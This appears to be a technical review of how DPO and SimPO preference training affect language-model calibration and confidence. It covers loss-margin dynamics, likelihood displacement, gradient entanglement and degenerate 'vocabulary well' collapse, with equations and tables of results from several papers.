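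Correct labels may help calibration, but the table can't establish that they explain the rest of the spread. ECE rose in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where the preferred answers could be false, and stayed level or fell on familiar tasks where the preferred answers were correct by construction. However, the models that Parikh and colleagues trained on MMLU also learned from correct answers, and their average ECE on unfamiliar datasets rose by 0.021, about as much as after one epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback. The experiments with correct answers also used a different model, mostly questions with a fixed set of options, and another measure of confidence. No experiment here varied the labels while holding those things fixed.

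Every "before" model in the table already had an ECE above 0.1, and Mistral-7B-Instruct had an implied mean confidence of 0.835, which left limited room for confidence to rise. These experiments therefore could not have shown a model going from good calibration to bad at the preference stage alone. The comparison of three Mistral-7B versions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* comes closer, but it covers only one lineage.

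## A loss that keeps widening the gap between answers

Huang and colleagues trained one model with DPO for ten epochs, and its ECE ended at 0.410, higher than after any of the one-epoch runs. They attribute this to the loss, which keeps falling as the chosen and rejected responses are pushed further apart, however far apart they already are. The preference margin therefore keeps growing, which widens the gap between the model's top two token scores and raises its confidence. Xie and colleagues similarly argue that DPO necessarily pushes a model towards overconfidence in the preferred output, although ECE fell in their own DPO run.

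How the loss behaves on a training pair and how token scores become confidence both follow from simple mathematics. The claim that wider margins on training pairs also produce larger score gaps on unrelated questions is empirical, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

### From the gradient to the confidence

Write $D = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$ for how much more log-probability the chosen response has gained than the rejected one since the start of training, so that the preference margin is $\beta D$. The DPO loss changes with $D$ at the rate

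$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial D} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)$$

The function $\sigma$ is positive for every finite input, so this derivative is always negative and the loss on a single pair has no minimum at any finite margin.

But the derivative shrinks quickly. The weight $\sigma(-\beta D)$, which starts at 0.5, is down to 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.0025 at 6. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, worked out what this means for a model that can give only two responses. If the margin $m = \beta D$ starts at zero, then after training time $t$ it satisfies

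$$e^{m} + m = 1 + \beta^2 t$$

so it grows without limit, but only logarithmically. Reaching a margin of 2 takes 8.4 units of time (in units of $1/\beta^2$), reaching 4 takes 58, and reaching 6 takes 408. Each further step of 2 multiplies the total training time by about seven. To fit real training runs to this curve, Xu and colleagues had to replace beta with a fitted value between roughly a quarter and a half of the nominal one.

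In practice training stops somewhere. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, treats a pair as finished once its derivative falls below a tolerance $\tau$, which stands for noise in the gradient, the decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps. Solving for the margin at that point gives

$$\beta D^{*} = \log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big)$$

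for any beta above $2\tau$. He estimated $\tau$ at about 0.0006 for a small Qwen model trained with plain gradient descent. With a beta of 0.1, the margin would then stop at about 5.1.

Both calculations assume that a small gradient means a small step. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so steps can stay fairly large even when the gradient is small. Xu and colleagues conclude that Adam changes how fast the margin grows, but not whether it has a limit. The slow logarithmic schedule therefore doesn't guarantee that margins will stay modest when training with Adam.

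Confidence depends on a different margin, the gap between the two highest logits. If only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by $M$, the top token has a probability of $\sigma(M)$, which is 0.73 for a margin of 1, 0.95 for 3, and 0.99 for 4.5. With more possible tokens, these values are upper limits. For example, if ten other tokens all have logits 3 below the top token's, its probability is 0.67 rather than 0.95.

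The curve is also nearly flat at the top. Raising a logit margin from 3.6 to 4.5 lifts the upper limit only from 0.973 to 0.989, while raising it from 1 to 2 lifts the limit from 0.73 to 0.88. An increase in the average logit margin can therefore raise confidence a lot or very little, depending on whether it comes from questions where the margin was small or already large.

### Pressure per token in DPO and SimPO

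The SimPO loss has the same shape as the DPO loss, so its derivative never reaches zero either. Huang and colleagues conclude that SimPO has the same weakness, and Xu and colleagues find that standard SimPO has no finite stationary point.

The two methods differ greatly in how soon the pressure fades. In the gradients given by Meng and colleagues, the push on each token's log-probability is beta times the weight for DPO, and beta times the weight divided by the response length for SimPO. The table applies these formulas to a pair of 200-token responses, with a beta of 0.1 for DPO, and a beta of 2 and a gamma of 1 for SimPO. The gap is the chosen response's lead in average log-probability per token, measured in nats (natural-log units).

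| Gap per token | DPO weight | DPO push per token | SimPO weight | SimPO push per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.73 | 0.0073 |
| 0.13 | 0.069 | 0.0069 | 0.68 | 0.0068 |
| 0.25 | 0.0067 | 0.00067 | 0.62 | 0.0062 |
| 0.5 | 0.000045 | 0.0000045 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |

At first, DPO's gradient is about seven times as large as SimPO's. The gradients are equal at an average gap of 0.13 nats per token, and at 0.25 nats SimPO's is about nine times as large as DPO's. By then the chosen response's total log-probability is 50 nats higher than the rejected response's, which DPO scales to a margin of 5. SimPO uses only the average gap of 0.25, which is half of the 0.5 it needs to reach its target.

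The comparison assumes that the two responses have the same length and that the reference model gave them equal probability. Without equal probability, DPO's margin would differ from the raw gap. The figures also depend heavily on response length. For five-token answers, SimPO pushes harder from the beginning, at 0.29 per token against DPO's 0.05. The figures are derivatives of the loss and don't measure how much the model changes. Learning rates differ between runs, and Kruzhilov notes that AdamW, a common variant of Adam, partly hides differences in gradient scale. These caveats don't remove the qualitative difference, which is that DPO's pressure on long responses fades early and SimPO's doesn't.

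If the lasting pressure determined confidence, SimPO should widen the logit margin more than DPO, at least in long runs. In Huang and colleagues' one-epoch comparison, the average logit margin at the first token of the answer rose from 3.61 to 3.92 under DPO but only to 3.80 under SimPO. That fits DPO's stronger push at the start. They don't report a longer SimPO run, which would be a better test.

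### From training pairs to unrelated questions

Huang and colleagues' central theorem concerns a preference pair about something the reference model hasn't learned, so the model gives both responses a similar and very low probability. They correctly state that the derivative is negative at every finite margin, but this alone doesn't establish their conclusion that training drives the logit margin at the first token to infinity and the entropy there to zero.

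One gap in the proof is the step from whole responses to the first token. The preference margin adds up differences over every token in both responses. A lead of 50 nats over 200 tokens may be a quarter of a nat per token, and if both responses open with the same word, that word contributes nothing. The chosen response's probability also can't exceed 1, so past some point the margin can grow only if the rejected response becomes less likely. That drop alone doesn't determine which other text becomes more likely, or whether the model becomes more confident.

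The proof also covers only one pair at a time. In real training, thousands of pairs share the same parameters, and a change that widens one margin may narrow another. The total gradient can then be zero even when no single pair's derivative is. In a simple case from Xu and colleagues, 10% of the labels for the same comparison are flipped at random, and the DPO margin settles at log 9, or about 2.2. Ordinary preference data rarely contain both labels for one pair, so this limit on the margin is usually absent.

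Another problem is that the theorem's proof assumes the reference model's entropy is close to its maximum, which is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 10.4 nats for Mistral-7B. Before DPO, the model's average entropy at the first token on the test questions was 0.91 nats. The proof therefore describes a much less certain model than the one in the experiment.

Qwen3-8B was less certain than Mistral, with an entropy of 1.65 nats, so the theorem implies that it was at greater risk of divergence. Under DPO, however, its logit margin stayed at about 2.20. Huang and colleagues call this a negative control and attribute the stability to the high entropy, even though their theorem predicts divergence when entropy is high. One run on one other model can't refute the whole account, but it does show that training on a loss with no finite minimum doesn't always widen test-time logit margins.

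The Mistral runs also suggest that training margins are only weakly linked to margins and confident errors on the factual test questions. Margins on the UltraFeedback training pairs peaked at 36.71, while the average logit margin on the test questions rose by only about 0.3. With HH-RLHF, the training peak was 9.03 and the test margin rose by less than 0.06. Yet the HH-RLHF run added 103 confident errors, while the UltraFeedback run added only 15 to 26, depending on the table. If growing margins caused confident errors, the UltraFeedback run should have added more.

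| One-epoch run on Mistral-7B-Instruct | First-token logit margin | Confident errors (0.95 or above) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.61 | 1,615 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 3.67 | 1,718 |
| SimPO on UltraFeedback | 3.80 | 1,687 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 3.92 | 1,641 |

Among the three trained models, those with larger logit margins make fewer confident errors. Three runs without repeats can't establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that the margin at the first token drives the number of confident errors after one epoch.

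### Supervised fine-tuning has no finite optimum either

A derivative that never vanishes is not enough to ruin calibration, since SFT has one too without the same problem. Its cross-entropy loss on a target token keeps falling until the token's probability is exactly 1, which requires an infinite logit margin. Guo and colleagues blamed this feature of cross-entropy for overconfident image classifiers years before DPO. In the two-response model of Xu and colleagues, SFT on the chosen response follows the same equation as DPO with a beta of 1 and a reference model that rates the responses equally.

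Huang and colleagues recognise the similarity but argue that SFT is naturally milder. They say that a target token's probability under SFT tends to stay between about 0.60 and 0.85 because people phrase the same thing in different ways, whereas DPO multiplies the gradient by a preference weight that they describe as an accelerator. But in their own derivation that multiplier is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D)$. With a beta of 0.1, it starts at 0.05 and stays below 0.1, so it makes the push on a chosen token weaker than SFT's. And at a probability of 0.60, the SFT push on a token is still 0.40, which is far from zero. Other training examples hold SFT back by continuing the same text with different words, and their pushes balance when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

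The narrower claim that DPO keeps lowering the rejected response's probability for longer than SFT does hold up. SFT lowers it only indirectly, by raising the chosen response's probability, and this effect fades as the rejected response becomes rare. DPO lowers it directly. Xu and colleagues' formulas allow a comparison, assuming equal learning rates, a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that rates the two responses equally. When the rejected response has a probability of 0.1, DPO lowers it at less than half the speed of SFT. At 0.01 DPO is about four times as fast, and at 0.001 about 33 times as fast.

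The lower learning rates used for preference training offset much of this. Meng and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for preference training, which is 20 to 67 times lower. The continued widening of the gap should therefore matter most when training makes many passes over the same pairs.

### Where in the network the confidence appears

According to the theorem, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge lowers its loss by scaling up the logits at the very end of the network. Huang and colleagues looked for this in the first token of Mistral-7B's answers. They used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it were the final layer. The logit margin stayed at 0.3 or below up to layer 26 of 32, then rose past 4 within about three layers.

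This describes confident answers in general and is weak evidence of what training does. The researchers selected only answers that ended with a confidence of at least 0.95, which guaranteed a large final margin. The same late rise appeared in right and wrong answers, and in both the base and chat models. On average, wrong answers settled on their final token at layer 27.9 in the base model and 28.4 in the chat model.

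The probe also compares a base model with a finished chat model, so it can't isolate the effect of DPO. At layer 16, halfway up the network, the chat model's entropy was already 2.72 standard deviations lower, a very large difference by the usual conventions. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that overconfidence emerges strictly in the late layers. It is also unclear how much a low margin in the middle layers means, because a hidden state may contain information in a form that the output layer can't yet decode.

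A second experiment did include a model after ten epochs of DPO. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the hidden states to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones. At layer 31, the AUROC was 0.809 for the base model and 0.804 after DPO, a difference well within the error bars, so the hidden states carried as much information about correctness as before. In a separate test on answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more, the AUROC of the model's own confidence fell from 0.612 to 0.564 after DPO. These results suggest that DPO damaged the model's expressed uncertainty more than the internal signal.

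Independent work provides little evidence that post-training changes the mechanisms in the final layers. Some neurons in these layers, called entropy neurons, mainly adjust how spread out the output probabilities are without changing which token is most likely. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models have largely the same entropy neurons, with nearly identical properties. The paper compared the neurons' weights, so post-training could still change how strongly they activate.

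### Ten epochs on the same 3,000 pairs

The long training run is the best evidence for the theory because it gives a small but persistent push time to accumulate. Huang and colleagues continued DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct for ten passes over the 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested the model on the 22,267 factual questions during training. The table's implied mean confidence is again accuracy plus ECE, which assumes the model is overconfident in every bin.

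| Epoch | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence | First-token logit margin | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 0.282 | 75.8% | 3.61 | 1,630 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 0.324 | 79.2% | 3.92 | 1,890 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 0.354 | 81.2% | 4.12 | 2,045 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 0.391 | 82.9% | 4.38 | 2,409 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 0.410 | 83.9% | 4.51 | 2,137 |

At face value, ECE rose by 12.8 points, 8.1 from higher confidence and 4.7 from lower accuracy. The logit margin grew at every step, as the theory predicts. First-token entropy fell from 0.80 after one epoch to 0.52 after ten.

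Other parts of the table fit the margin theory less well. Between epochs 8 and 10, the logit margin and ECE kept rising, but the number of confident errors fell by 272. Some of the earlier increase also came from the model being wrong more often. By the tenth epoch it gave about 1,050 more wrong answers than after the first. If 14% of those had been confident, the same share as at the start, they would have added about 150 of the 507 extra confident errors. The margin theory also doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. The corollary that links it to ECE assumes that the model's knowledge stays the same while its margins grow.

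The first row is also doubtful, because the paper's other tables put ECE after one epoch near 0.378. The untrained model, with an accuracy of 47.8% and an ECE of 0.357, is a safer starting point. Its implied mean confidence was already 83.5%, so over ten epochs of DPO confidence rose by only 0.4 points while accuracy fell by 4.9 points. On this reading, nearly all of the rise in ECE came from lost accuracy, and the sharper probabilities at the first token hardly changed the average confidence over whole answers. The published figures aren't enough to determine which reading is right.

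Only one other run has measurements of the effect over more than one epoch. On an SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B, a second epoch of DPO raised the logit margin from 1.77 to 1.86 and the number of confident errors from 102 to 132. The direction matches the Mistral run, but the increase in confident errors is 30 answers out of 22,267.

### Capping the margin

If endless margin growth causes the damage, a loss that stops rewarding it should prevent the damage. Huang and colleagues tested this with bounded dynamic margin DPO (BDM-DPO), which replaces the preference margin in the loss with the smaller of the margin and a ceiling:

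$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDM}} = -\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta D,\; M_{\max})\big), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\Big(-c\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln |V|}\Big)$$

Here $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's entropy at the first token after the prompt, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $M_0$ and $c$ are constants, set to 3.8 and 1 in the main description. Once the margin passes the ceiling, the pair's gradient is exactly zero, so the pair no longer affects the model. The ceiling is lower for prompts where the reference model is less certain.

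| Epoch | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence | First-token logit margin | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 0.279 | 75.5% | 3.60 | 1,591 |
| 5 | 47.5% | 0.298 | 77.3% | 3.74 | 1,610 |
| 8 | 47.6% | 0.332 | 80.8% | 3.78 | 1,559 |
| 10 | 47.6% | 0.363 | 83.9% | 3.77 | 1,480 |

With the cap, accuracy stayed at 47.6%, and after ten epochs the model made 657 fewer confident errors than with standard DPO. ECE still rose to 0.363. The implied mean confidence, again calculated by adding accuracy and ECE from the published table, is 83.9%, the same as for standard DPO. The 4.7-point difference in final ECE therefore comes entirely from the accuracy that the cap preserved. The cap moved some wrong answers below the 0.95 threshold but didn't lower average confidence.

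The starting ECE of 0.279 is also in doubt here, because the paper's other tables give BDM-DPO about 0.361 after one epoch. If 0.361 is correct, neither ECE nor mean confidence changed much over the next nine epochs, so there was no rise for the cap to stop. Either way, the two methods end at the same implied confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that a bounded preference margin keeps a model's average confidence down.

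It's also unclear how the cap helped. Huang and colleagues write that it holds the logit margin below 3.8, but the cap applies to the preference margin, a different quantity. With a beta of 0.1, a preference margin of 3.8 means that the chosen response has gained 38 nats on the rejected one. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, doubling $M_0$ from 2 to 4 raised the first-token logit margin by only 0.03 to 0.04, and that margin was about 3.3 even with $M_0$ at 2. The main run's logit margin levelled off close to 3.8, but this seems to be a coincidence.

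A simpler explanation is that the cap reduces the total amount of training. Pairs stop contributing once they reach the cap, so later epochs change the model less. Stopping standard DPO early would have a similar effect, and after one epoch standard DPO had lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. Comparing BDM-DPO with a standard DPO model that had moved equally far from the reference model would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report this comparison.

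Making the ceiling depend on entropy appears to have little effect. For a prompt with an entropy of 0.91 nats, Mistral's average on the test questions, it lowers the ceiling only from 3.8 to about 3.5. In the pilot, there were 142 confident errors with a fixed ceiling and 138 to 143 with the entropy-dependent versions, compared with 153 for standard DPO and 140 for the untrained model.

Other attempts to limit how far the loss widens the gap are also inconclusive. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) tested a loss whose gradient is zero once a pair is easy, and it performed consistently worse than DPO on small models. The paper's explanation is that small models need the easy pairs to learn basic patterns. Xu and colleagues instead gave SimPO's margin a finite target by treating 5% of each label as reversed. Their version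 did well on IFEval, a test of instruction following. But with their settings, the margin stops growing only when the chosen response leads by about 29 nats per token, which would require the rejected response to have an average token probability of roughly 10⁻¹³ or less. No ordinary run would reach that margin, so the good result is very unlikely to have come from reaching the limit.

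## Where probability goes when both responses become less likely

The DPO and SimPO losses can fall even when both responses in a pair become less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability drops faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. A model's probabilities over all possible outputs sum to one, so any probability the pair loses moves to other outputs. If it goes to a single wrong answer, the model may make a confident error. If it spreads over thousands of tokens, the model becomes less confident overall and may produce incoherent text.

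### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model can answer a question only with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and a preference pair favours "No" over "Never". DPO with a beta of 0.1 could change the probabilities like this:

| | Before | After some training | After half as much again |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.00002 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
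| Log-probability gained by "No" relative to "Never" | 0 | 4.16 | 6.24 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The loss keeps falling even as "No" loses probability. In the middle column, the model's answer has switched to "Yes", but its confidence is 0.68, lower than the 0.85 it started with. Its confidence rises above 0.85 only with more training. Displacement can therefore reduce accuracy before it increases confidence.

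This wouldn't happen if training could adjust the three logits separately. DPO would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" by the same amount and leave "Yes" unchanged, so the probability of "No" would always rise. In a real model, one update to shared parameters changes many logits at many positions in the text. Three papers from 2024 give different explanations of how this can lower the probability of the chosen response.

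### Pairs with similar representations

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, coined the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss decreases. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

The explanation starts from how a model computes logits. At each position the network produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and every token in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the hidden state. For a pair of one-token responses, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the logit of every other token whose vector points that way.

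The table above follows this rule. It uses the fixed vectors (1, 0) for "No", (1.2, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 0.5) for "Yes". The chosen vector minus the rejected one is (−0.2, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden state changes the logit of "No" by −0.2, that of "Never" by −1.24 and that of "Yes" by +0.7. The subtraction cancels most of what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remaining vector happens to point partly in the direction of "Yes".

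Razin and colleagues tested this by using DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, and repeated each experiment with ten different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. These are the largest drops during training, not the drops at the end of it.

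Some of the displacement was harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space. Measuring confidence from the original "Yes" token alone would show a large drop, although the meaning of the answer hadn't changed.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how strongly a pair should cause displacement. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden states over the chosen response and $H_l$ for the same sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

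$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. Simply counting how many edits separate the two texts did not predict displacement.

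They also showed that it can change a model's behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores avoided this, which supports the claim that similar pairs caused the drop.

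The theory is better at predicting which pairs lose probability than where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the responses that gain are hard to characterise outside simple settings. They add that displacement may often be benign, since preference training usually improves instruction following. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also finds that DPO and SimPO improve generation despite displacement, which it traces mainly to unusual, low-probability tokens. A fall in the chosen response's probability by itself is therefore weak evidence of harm.

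### Squeezing onto the model's favourite

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, make a more specific prediction about where the probability goes. They start from what happens when training pushes down a single token $l$. If the model gives token $j$ the probability $\pi_j$, a step of size $\eta$ changes its logit by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,(\pi_j - \mathbb{1}[j=l])$$

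where the last term is 1 for the rejected token and 0 for all others. Every other logit rises in proportion to the token's current probability, so the model's favourite gains the most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one with a step of 1. The favourite rises to 0.96, the rejected token falls to 0.002, and the middle token falls to 0.04, although training never targeted it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely, as it often is when the responses in the data come from other models or from people.

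DPO also pushes up the chosen response's probability, which partly prevents squeezing. At the first token where the two responses differ, the side effects of the two pushes cancel, leaving only a rise for the chosen token and a fall for the rejected one. After that point, the preceding text differs between the responses, so the side effects no longer cancel exactly. Squeezing should therefore arise mostly later in the responses, though shared parameters can carry it to other positions and prompts.

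Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using Pythia and Qwen models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. The chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all became less likely. They also looked at the model's most likely token at every position, given the preceding part of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. For a 100-token response, that would raise their geometric mean probability from 0.32 to 0.53.

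Of the three 2024 experiments, this one is the most relevant to calibration, because the probability of the top token is the model's confidence in its next word. But the next word in an open-ended reply is usually neither right nor wrong, and Ren and Sutherland didn't check whether confidence rose more on false statements than on true ones.

To test this explanation, they fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely. The top tokens then gained probability more slowly during DPO, as the explanation predicts.

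Later work found the same pattern in code and in models that take images as well as text. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked several versions of 500 programming answers and found that DPO made all the versions less likely while the top tokens gained probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied image-and-text models, attributes squeezing to easy rejected responses whose gradient DPO does not damp enough. On that view, preference training can avoid squeezing.

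Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how the effect grows from one step to the next. They treat a push away from the rejected response as ordinary training with a negative learning rate. Let $e_k$ be the difference between the model's probabilities and the target along one direction in logit space, and $\lambda_k$ the curvature of the loss in that direction. One step gives approximately

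$$e_k^{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\mu\lambda_k)\,e_k$$

where $\mu$ is a positive constant. With a positive learning rate $\eta$, the difference shrinks. With a negative one, the bracket exceeds 1, so the difference grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is highest.

A toy model with three classes was first trained on class 0, then trained to lower the probability of class 1. Class 2 lost probability too, and only class 0 gained. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at a slightly shifted point to discourage steep curvature. On GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the probability of the chosen responses and stopped the most confident response from gaining probability. This supports the view that curvature helps shift probability to the most confident response in language models. The experiment tracked the probabilities of responses but not whether they were correct, so it doesn't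 show that calibration improved.

### Coupled gradients

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain when the two responses rise or fall together. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and $g_l$ the same for the rejected response. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

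$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx C\,(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \approx C\,(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2)$$

where $C$ is positive. The chosen response falls whenever the dot product of the gradients exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. For example, if the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the dot product is 5, the chosen response changes by −1 and the rejected one by −4, in units of $C$. The gap still grows by 3. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. With other values, both responses can rise together.

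SimPO has a similar condition, but with each gradient divided by the length of its response. This normalization helps when the responses differ greatly in length, but it did not prevent displacement in experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, where the average log-probabilities of both responses fell.

In the most informative experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to classify the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were only "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. When both ended with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen response became less likely, and a longer shared ending made the drop larger. The gradients for the two responses pointed in opposing directions at the tokens that differed but were closely aligned at the shared words, so lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowered that of the chosen one.

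This affects how researchers should measure confidence. Yuan and colleagues didn't compute calibration, but their theory predicts that when two responses differ in one word, the right label gains probability while the words after it lose some. In the same run, confidence read from the label token could therefore rise while confidence averaged over the whole answer falls.

The one-word result also seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues, who saw large drops in probability with one-token answers. The two theories assume that different parts of the model change. Yuan and colleagues keep the hidden state fixed and train only the output layer, while Razin and colleagues let the hidden state change, so related tokens can gain probability at the chosen token's expense. Real training changes both the hidden state and the output layer, so the outcome can depend on the model and the tokens.

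Overlapping gradients are common in real preference data. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, computed the dot product of the chosen and rejected gradients for UltraFeedback pairs on an SFT version of Llama-3-8B and found it positive in 71.4% of them. One pair had "Female." as both the chosen and the rejected answer. The chosen response becomes less likely only when the dot product exceeds the squared length of the chosen gradient, and the 71.4% figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

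Gradient entanglement explains why both responses become less likely, but it doesn't predict which outputs gain probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) similarly notes that in DPO generally, two models can lower the same preference loss while redistributing probability in very different ways.

### A shared shift inside the model

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, looked inside models whose text had broken down and found a different destination for the lost probability. Preference training had moved the final hidden states by nearly the same vector at every position, on every prompt, and for both chosen and rejected responses. They call this vector the common-mode offset and calculate it as the average change in the hidden state:

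$$\bar b = \operatorname{mean}\,(h_t - h_t^{\text{base}})$$

Here $h_t$ is the trained model's final hidden state at position $t$, $h_t^{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's, and the average is over the positions in a sample of rejected responses.

The offset lowers the scores of both responses almost equally, so it barely changes the ranking loss. In four runs that collapsed, adding it to the starting model lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on average. The loss therefore put little pressure on the model to reverse the shift.

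The damage occurs when the offset points towards the vector of one token and raises that token's logit everywhere. Li and colleagues call such a token a vocabulary well. They define the dose at each position as the boost the offset gives this token divided by the lead that the starting model's top token had over it. In 510 snapshots taken during training, a well never became the top token at most positions while the median dose was below 1. A dose above 1 did not guarantee a well, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 and its text stayed nearly as fluent as before.

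Their main experiments used a ranking loss that, like SimPO, averages log-probabilities per token, but it had no target margin, and beta was usually only 0.12. They trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four responses about driving decisions, ranked by safety. On new lists, the model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time. Yet 89% of the probability lost by its usual tokens went to a single token, "textt", and 96% of its samples were degenerate, mostly repeating that token.

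They repeated this with 17 base-model lineages of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the base training budget of 504 steps. Twelve of those developed a single-token well, and two mostly cycled through forms of the words "collision" or "crash". Two of the three that did not collapse were trained for at most three times the base budget.

Li and colleagues count a run as collapsed if most of the released probability goes to a well, even when few samples look broken. Only 7.7% of samples from Qwen2.5-0.5B were degenerate, compared with around 20% for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Some wells appear only after the visible answer has ended, so standard repetition counts miss them. The 14 of 17 therefore counts models in which a well took most of the released probability, and fewer than that had become useless.

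Four tests examined whether the offset causes the wells:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Apply only the offset to the starting model, or only the rest of the hidden-state change | The offset alone made the well the top token at nearly every position in the rejected responses, and the rest of the change rarely did |
| Hide the offset from the loss by subtracting it when scoring rejected responses | No well formed in the main Llama-2 run |
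| Transplant the offset into a base model during generation | The well token dominated on every held-out prompt, but random vectors of the same length produced no well |
| Subtract half of the offset's effect from a collapsed model | Degenerate samples fell from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts |

Together these results are strong causal evidence, at least for the models tested. Removing only the part of the offset that pointed at the well token didn't help because the model collapsed onto another token instead, so the problem is the shared shift rather than a single faulty token.

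Squeezing can't explain these wells, because it shifts probability toward tokens that already have high probability. The well tokens typically started 17 to 39 nats below the most probable token, which made them at least ten million times less likely.

### Why the loss function matters

Li and colleagues also compared losses on the same UltraFeedback pairs. They define a loss's demand as the lead per token at which its gradient is almost zero, which they set at a scaled margin of 5. The demand is $5/\beta$ for their per-token loss, $(5+\gamma)/\beta$ for SimPO, and $5/(\beta|y|)$ for DPO, where $|y|$ is the length of the response. It summarizes the earlier per-token comparison of DPO and SimPO in one number.

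| Loss and starting model | Budget | Demand (nats per token) | Dose | Degenerate samples | Preferred over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2 base | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Same, with a reference model | 3× | 42 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO with adapters, Llama-2 base | 3× | 2.4 | 0.53 | 28% | 6% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-2 base | 1× | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
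| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-2 base | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3.1 base | 3× | 2.4 | 1.30 | 86% | 3% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3 SFT | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, all parameters, Llama-3 SFT | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO with adapters, Llama-2 base | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

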